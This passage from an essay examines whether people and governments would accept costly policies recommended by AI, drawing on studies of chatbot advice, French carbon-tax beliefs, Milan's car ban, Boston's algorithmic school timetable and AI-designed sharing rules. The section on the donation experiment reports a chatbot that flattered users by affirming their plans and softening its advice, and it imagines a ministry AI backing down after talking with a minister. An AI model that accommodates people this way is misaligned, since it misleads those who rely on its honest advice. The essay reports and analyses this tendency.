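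Publishing the advice given to some councils and keeping it private for others would test whether publicity makes the advice harder to refuse, but it would require still more councils. Testing for drift would take several years. Some councils would use AI for their everyday paperwork and others would not, and at the end all of them would be advised to give up some privilege or power.

Recruitment would be the hardest problem, because the council leaders who guard their privileges most closely would be the least likely to hand over a draft budget. The trial would therefore probably exaggerate how willing councils are to follow advice that reduces their leaders' privileges or power. There are too few national governments to test in this way, and their leaders have more to lose.

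## Would citizens accept a sacrifice that a machine recommends?

Politicians rarely take part in experiments on their own privileges, but members of the public do, and their reactions matter to any minister who wants to keep her seat. If voters would accept a loss because an AI system recommended it, the minister could follow the advice and cite it in her defence. Many people say they trust AI systems, and many say they follow chatbots' advice, but few researchers have measured what people do when the advice would cost them money.

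### Trusting the chatbot and keeping the money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for a £97 prize. Each person decided beforehand how much of it they would keep and how much would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some first discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

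| | Chatbot | Another person | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Advisers who suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed what the person planned | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average number of words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |

People rated the chatbot more rational, more convincing and much more trustworthy than the human advisers. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the typical person advised by the chatbot trusted it more than about four in five of the people advised by humans trusted their advisers.

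The trust did not lead to larger gifts. People who talked to the chatbot gave £4.60 less on average than people who got no advice, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11 times in 100. The chatbot's true effect probably lay between lowering gifts by £10 and raising them by £1. Among those who got advice, the amount they had in mind before the conversation best predicted their final gift.

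The lottery should have made generosity easier, because people were giving away only a chance of money they had never held. A haulier who loses a fuel discount gives up something he already has and has planned around. About a third of the people with a human adviser suspected they were talking to a machine, but the pattern of giving was the same when the researchers excluded them.

People do take a machine's advice when they gain from it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI assistant then gave its own verdict, and participants could revise their answer. When they revised, they nearly always moved towards the AI's verdict, and they moved furthest when it contradicted a belief they held strongly. The researchers paid participants for accuracy, so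 taking good advice earned them more.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues gave people written advice before a task in which they could earn more money by lying. Advice to lie made people lie more, while advice to be honest had no effect, and it made no difference whether an AI or a person had written the advice. This is roughly what one would expect if people used advice mainly as permission to do what already suited them.

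### A chatbot that asks for less

The chatbot in the donation experiment never pressed anyone very hard or challenged a plan outright. When Maier and colleagues put the decision directly to the same model, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named a figure, it suggested about £37 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, whereas the model came to resemble the people it advised by accommodating their point of view.

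So the experiment can't show how people respond to a machine that recommends a real sacrifice and sticks to it. A chatbot that kept recommending £97 might have raised the gifts, or it might have annoyed people into giving nothing. Companies might hesitate to build such a chatbot because people rated an adviser, human or AI, as less manipulative the more it agreed with them.

Softening of this kind could affect both ministers and citizens. A finance ministry's AI system might recommend ending the fuel discount in a formal report, then accept a ten-year delay after an hour's conversation with the minister. A haulier could ask his own chatbot, which might run on the same model, whether the plan is fair to him. If it behaved as it did in the experiment, it would probably help him put his grievance into words.

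Chatbots can change people's minds when they are instructed to argue. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a language model debate more than 2,000 Americans, each about a conspiracy theory that person believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But giving up a conspiracy theory doesn't make people poorer, so the result may not extend to policies that would.

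### French households that did not believe good news

Citizens might also reject a policy because they wrongly think they would lose by it, and a computer can be used to tell them otherwise. France was a good place to test this. Its carbon tax rose from 7 euros a tonne in 2014 to 44.60 euros in 2018, and the government planned to raise it to 86.20 euros by 2022, with most of the extra revenue going into the general budget. In November 2018 hundreds of thousands of people began the yellow vest protests against fuel prices, and the government froze the tax.

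A few months later, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked 3,002 French people about a more generous plan, described in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020). It would raise the carbon tax by 50 euros a tonne and return all the revenue to the public in equal payments of 110 euros a year per adult. Rich households burn more fuel than poor ones, so most households would gain, 70 percent by the researchers' estimate. Only 14 percent of respondents thought theirs would, and 10 percent approved of the plan.

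The researchers then estimated whether each respondent's household would win or lose, as an AI adviser could do for a whole country. They based the estimate on the size of the person's home, how they heated it, how far they drove and how much fuel their car used. They told people the result and said that such estimates were right in five cases out of six, a rate they had checked against separate data.

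Among people who had expected to lose and learned that they would probably win, 12 percent changed their minds, compared with 82 percent of those who had expected to win and learned that they would probably lose. The second figure comes from only about 30 people, but the low end of its margin of error is 65 percent, still far above 12.

Douenne and Fabre checked whether the doubters knew something about their own lives that the formula missed. They looked at households whose estimated gain or loss was so large that the formula was right 99 percent of the time, and found them just as reluctant to believe good news. But these households had heard only that the estimate was right five times in six. They may also have accepted the arithmetic and still doubted that the government would keep paying the 110 euros, which was reasonable because the previous increases had mostly gone to the treasury.

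Dislike of the tax also seems to have shaped what people believed about it. Those who already approved of the plan were more likely to accept a correction, and supporters of the yellow vests were less likely. Rivers, Woerman and Yassin (2023), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion (2022)*, reanalysed the data behind the later, published version of the study. They confirmed that the estimates changed beliefs on average but urged caution about the differences between groups. Near the break-even point, people who heard "win" were roughly 25 percentage points more likely than people who heard "lose" to think they would not lose, and some of that gap must come from people accepting bad news.

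This weakens the hope that a truthful AI could get a reform passed by telling people how it would affect them. In the earlier example of 100 voters, the reform passed after an AI told 20 voters who had not expected to gain that they would. If only 12 percent of them believed it, two or three would switch sides and the reform would fail by about 58 votes to 42.

The French results also show how much acceptance depends on whether people believe what they are told. Convincing people that they would not lose raised their likelihood of accepting the tax by about 50 percentage points, according to Douenne and Fabre. They estimate in their working paper that approval could reach 90 percent if everyone believed this and also understood that the plan would help poorer households and cut emissions. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the few people whom the information persuaded.

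Paying people might convince them more than forecasting the payment, but Canada's experience is discouraging. From 2019 the government sent households regular rebates from its carbon tax. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in *Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing* (2022) that many Canadians underestimated what they received. Telling them the true amount did not raise support, and may have lowered it among Conservative voters. In 2025 the government set the consumer carbon tax to zero.

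Researchers calculated all these estimates with a formula. An AI system could go through a family's actual fuel bills with them and answer their objections, which might work better than one sentence in a survey. It would also have to avoid softening its answer for people who wanted to hear that the tax was a swindle.

### Drivers in Milan

Most French respondents who rejected the plan had nothing to lose by it, but a green policy in Milan cost some people a lot of money. In July 2018 the city's centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced Area B, which would ban the most polluting cars from about 70 percent of the city on weekdays. City officials designed it without an AI adviser, so it is evidence of how people react to such a loss, but not of how they react to advice from an AI.

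Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, surveyed 1,073 car owners in the zone. They compared owners of one banned type, older diesels, with owners of similar cars that the ban did not cover. The affected owners reported a median loss of 3,750 euros, about 17 percent of a typical resident's yearly income before tax. In the European Parliament elections of May 2019, they were 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, the right-wing populist party that had campaigned hardest against the ban. About 24 percent of the whole sample voted for Lega. The city had already announced the ban, but it did not apply to the affected owners' cars until that October.

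The affected owners objected to paying for clean air on behalf of everyone else, and thought taxpayers generally and big companies should bear more of the cost. They had not turned against environmental policy, and their views on the environment were much the same as other drivers', or slightly greener.

Owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely to switch to Lega than drivers the ban did not affect. Colantone and colleagues are cautious about this result because people had to apply for the money and the first round was open only to those on low incomes. Some may have received it after they voted. Still, the result fits the governing party's gains in Spain's coal regions.

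A minister who read this study might conclude that she could survive the fuel discount after all. Lega's gains came mostly from people who had previously voted for small parties, and the researchers found no measurable loss for the mayor's own party. Drivers who kept their cars and breathed cleaner air may have rewarded the party, though the study was not designed to detect this. Mayor Sala won re-election comfortably in 2021.

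### School start times in Boston

In Boston, a computer did draw up the plan. In 2017 the city's school district held a competition for a better way to run its school buses and set its timetable, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Because one bus serves several schools, each school's start time affects the others. The district wanted teenagers to start later so they could sleep more, and young children to get home before dark. It also wanted to save money and share the good start times more fairly between racial groups.

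By those standards the algorithm did very well. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27 to over 94 percent, while the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33 to 15 percent. The law professor Ellen Goodman writes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that about 54 percent of pupils in every major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, white pupils were the most likely to start in that window, and only 39 percent of them did.

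The new timetable would have changed the hours at 84 percent of Boston's 125 schools. Some elementary schools would have moved from a 9:30 start to 7:15, so parents would have had to find and pay for care from early afternoon. The school committee approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and families then saw the times for their own schools. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, and some parents came to a committee meeting with signs reading "Families over algorithms". Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said she would vote against the schools' budget. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable, writing that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (*Read Boston superintendent's letter on decision not to implement the new school*, 2017).

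The district had consulted about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff beforehand. As Buchanan and Tullock would have expected, Boston's parents could support later starts for teenagers in general, but agreement broke down once families saw from the list when their own children would have to get up.

Opposition to the plan went beyond privileged families defending their advantages. The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, but the Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because parents in low-wage jobs have the least freedom to rearrange their day. One month of after-school care for two children could cost over 700 dollars. CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests* reports that some parents called the plan "an assault on working families". The algorithm had shared out good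 start times equally, but how useful a start time was to a family depended on the parents' jobs.

The parents may not have cared much that an algorithm drew up the timetable. Their complaints were about sleep, childcare and jobs, and they would very likely have made the same complaints about a timetable drawn up by hand. The district kept the algorithm's bus routes, which did less visible harm to families, cut about 50 buses' worth of journeys and saved an estimated 3 to 5 million dollars a year. It gave up the timetable, which could have saved as much as 15 million dollars. The hypothetical minister would make the same kind of choice if she merged the grant forms and kept the fuel discount, except that here voters drove the choice.

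Joichi Ito, also of MIT, believed that people would have accepted the schedule if they had understood what it was for. Goodman is less sure, and suggests that too many families may have found it unacceptable, however well officials explained it. She points out that the team could have run the algorithm again with more weight on stability, which would have made the schedule somewhat less fair. Wu had proposed limiting each school's change to one hour a year. Nobody gave families a way to try out such alternatives or to appeal.

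### Sharing rules designed by an AI

Players in an online game have voted for an AI's rule for dividing money, even though it was less favorable to the richest players than some of the alternatives. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) put people in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received an equal number, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among them.

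The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained an AI to design a rule that would win as many of these simulated votes as possible. Real players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use in a final round for real money. The table shows what the rival rules would pay in the most unequal groups, where one player has 10 coins and the other three have 2 each, if everyone contributed all their coins.

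| Rival rule | Richest player gets back | Each poorer player gets back | Votes for the AI's rule, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 6.4 | 6.4 | 66.2% |
| 1.6 times what you put in | 16 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the share of your coins you put in | 6.4 | 6.4 | 54.5% |

The richest player could keep 10 coins by putting in nothing, so two of these rules gave him a reason to hold back. The AI's rule was closest to the last one, which rewarded people for the share of their coins they gave. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half, which made holding back expensive. It reduced the gap between rich and poor at the richer player's expense.

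The richest players had only a quarter of the votes, so the overall result could hide their opposition to the AI's rule. If 70 percent of the poorer players and 35 percent of the richest had backed the rule, it would still have won 61 percent of the vote. The rule also did no better than its closest rival in the most unequal groups, where it got 47.4 percent.

Rich players could also object by refusing to contribute. In a further experiment, the researchers trained an AI on simulated players who cared only about maximising their own coins. In unequal groups it produced a rule that paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest players soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and everyone did worse, including the poorer players. Although the rule favoured three of the four voters in each group, 57.2 percent of 736 people preferred the original rule. Governments that challenge a privileged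 group face the same difficulty, since owners can move their firms and their money.

The AI also beat human referees. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players to act as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. When 244 new players compared a human referee with the AI's rule, 63.3 percent chose the AI's. The human referees were less willing than the AI to give the richest player a low payout, and they rewarded poor players too little for giving a large share of what they had.

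These results don't show people deferring to a machine, because the players knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B". They chose between them after living under both, with a few pounds at stake. The researchers say that their results do not support "AI government", and they would leave elected people to carry out policy. The game does suggest that an AI could find a compromise that a majority prefers to the standard ones, and that experience may persuade people when forecasts do not. Experience had this effect in Stockholm, which in 2006 tried out a charge on cars entering the centre for seven months, against the wishes of most residents, who then narrowly voted to keep it.

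A later study is closer to the problem of climate and fish. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, recruited 4,952 people to play in groups of four. A planner handed out resources from a common pool, and players could keep what they got or return some with interest, which replenished the pool. The researchers trained an AI to act as the planner. It was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily gave less to players who kept too much. Groups earned more under it than under simpler policies, and the gains were spread fairly evenly.

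The researchers then studied what the AI was doing and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to players. This rule worked about as well, and players liked it better. For a government that wants the public's consent, that may be the most useful finding in either study. But the AI planner controlled the pool rather than advising anyone, so a selfish player could not vote down the cut in his share, whereas a fisheries minister can.

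### Asking people whether AI should govern

Polls on replacing politicians with machines give widely different answers. In a survey of 1,496 likely American voters under 40, taken from 31 October to 2 November 2025, 41 percent supported a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. 49 percent opposed it, including 35 percent who opposed it strongly, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025). The Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, sponsored the survey. Its spokesman called the results "stunning" and blamed young people's disillusionment with existing institutions.

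Americans of all ages seem much warier when asked about AI as they know it. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how much they trusted AI to "make ethical decisions", 5 percent said a great deal and 18 percent a fair amount. Asked how capable AI is now at writing legislation, "compared to people who do these things professionally", 12 percent thought it better and 47 percent worse. Asked about a decade from now, 17 percent expected it to be better and 44 percent worse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but their opinion of it had worsened.

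Age explains some of the gap between 41 percent and 12 percent, but the wording probably explains a good deal too. The phrase "an advanced AI system" encourages people to picture something wiser than the chatbot on their phone, and taking power from lawmakers appeals to people who dislike them. In a 2021 survey for Spain's IE University, 51 percent of Europeans liked the idea of giving some of their national parliament's seats to an AI that had access to their data. None of these questions mentioned a sacrifice. Asking whether people would let an AI system double their fuel tax would come closer to measuring deference, and would probably get a different answer.

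Research on perceived legitimacy finds that it matters who makes the final decision. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich compared three ways of making EU policy. Respondents tended to see an AI system that decided alone as illegitimate. When politicians and an AI system decided together, respondents judged the process and its results about as legitimate as when politicians decided alone. A minister would therefore lose little by admitting that she had consulted an AI system, though that might change if it recommended a policy her voters hated.

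People on the losing side of a decision may care most about whether they can challenge it. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people to judge hypothetical decisions that companies had made by algorithm. People considered a decision more legitimate when its outcome was good, and public notices and impact assessments made little difference. When the outcome was bad, the chance to appeal made the decision seem more legitimate, unless the algorithm had relied on something arbitrary or offensive, such as the day of the week or race. Boston's parents had no formal appeal procedure, so they appealed to the school committee instead.
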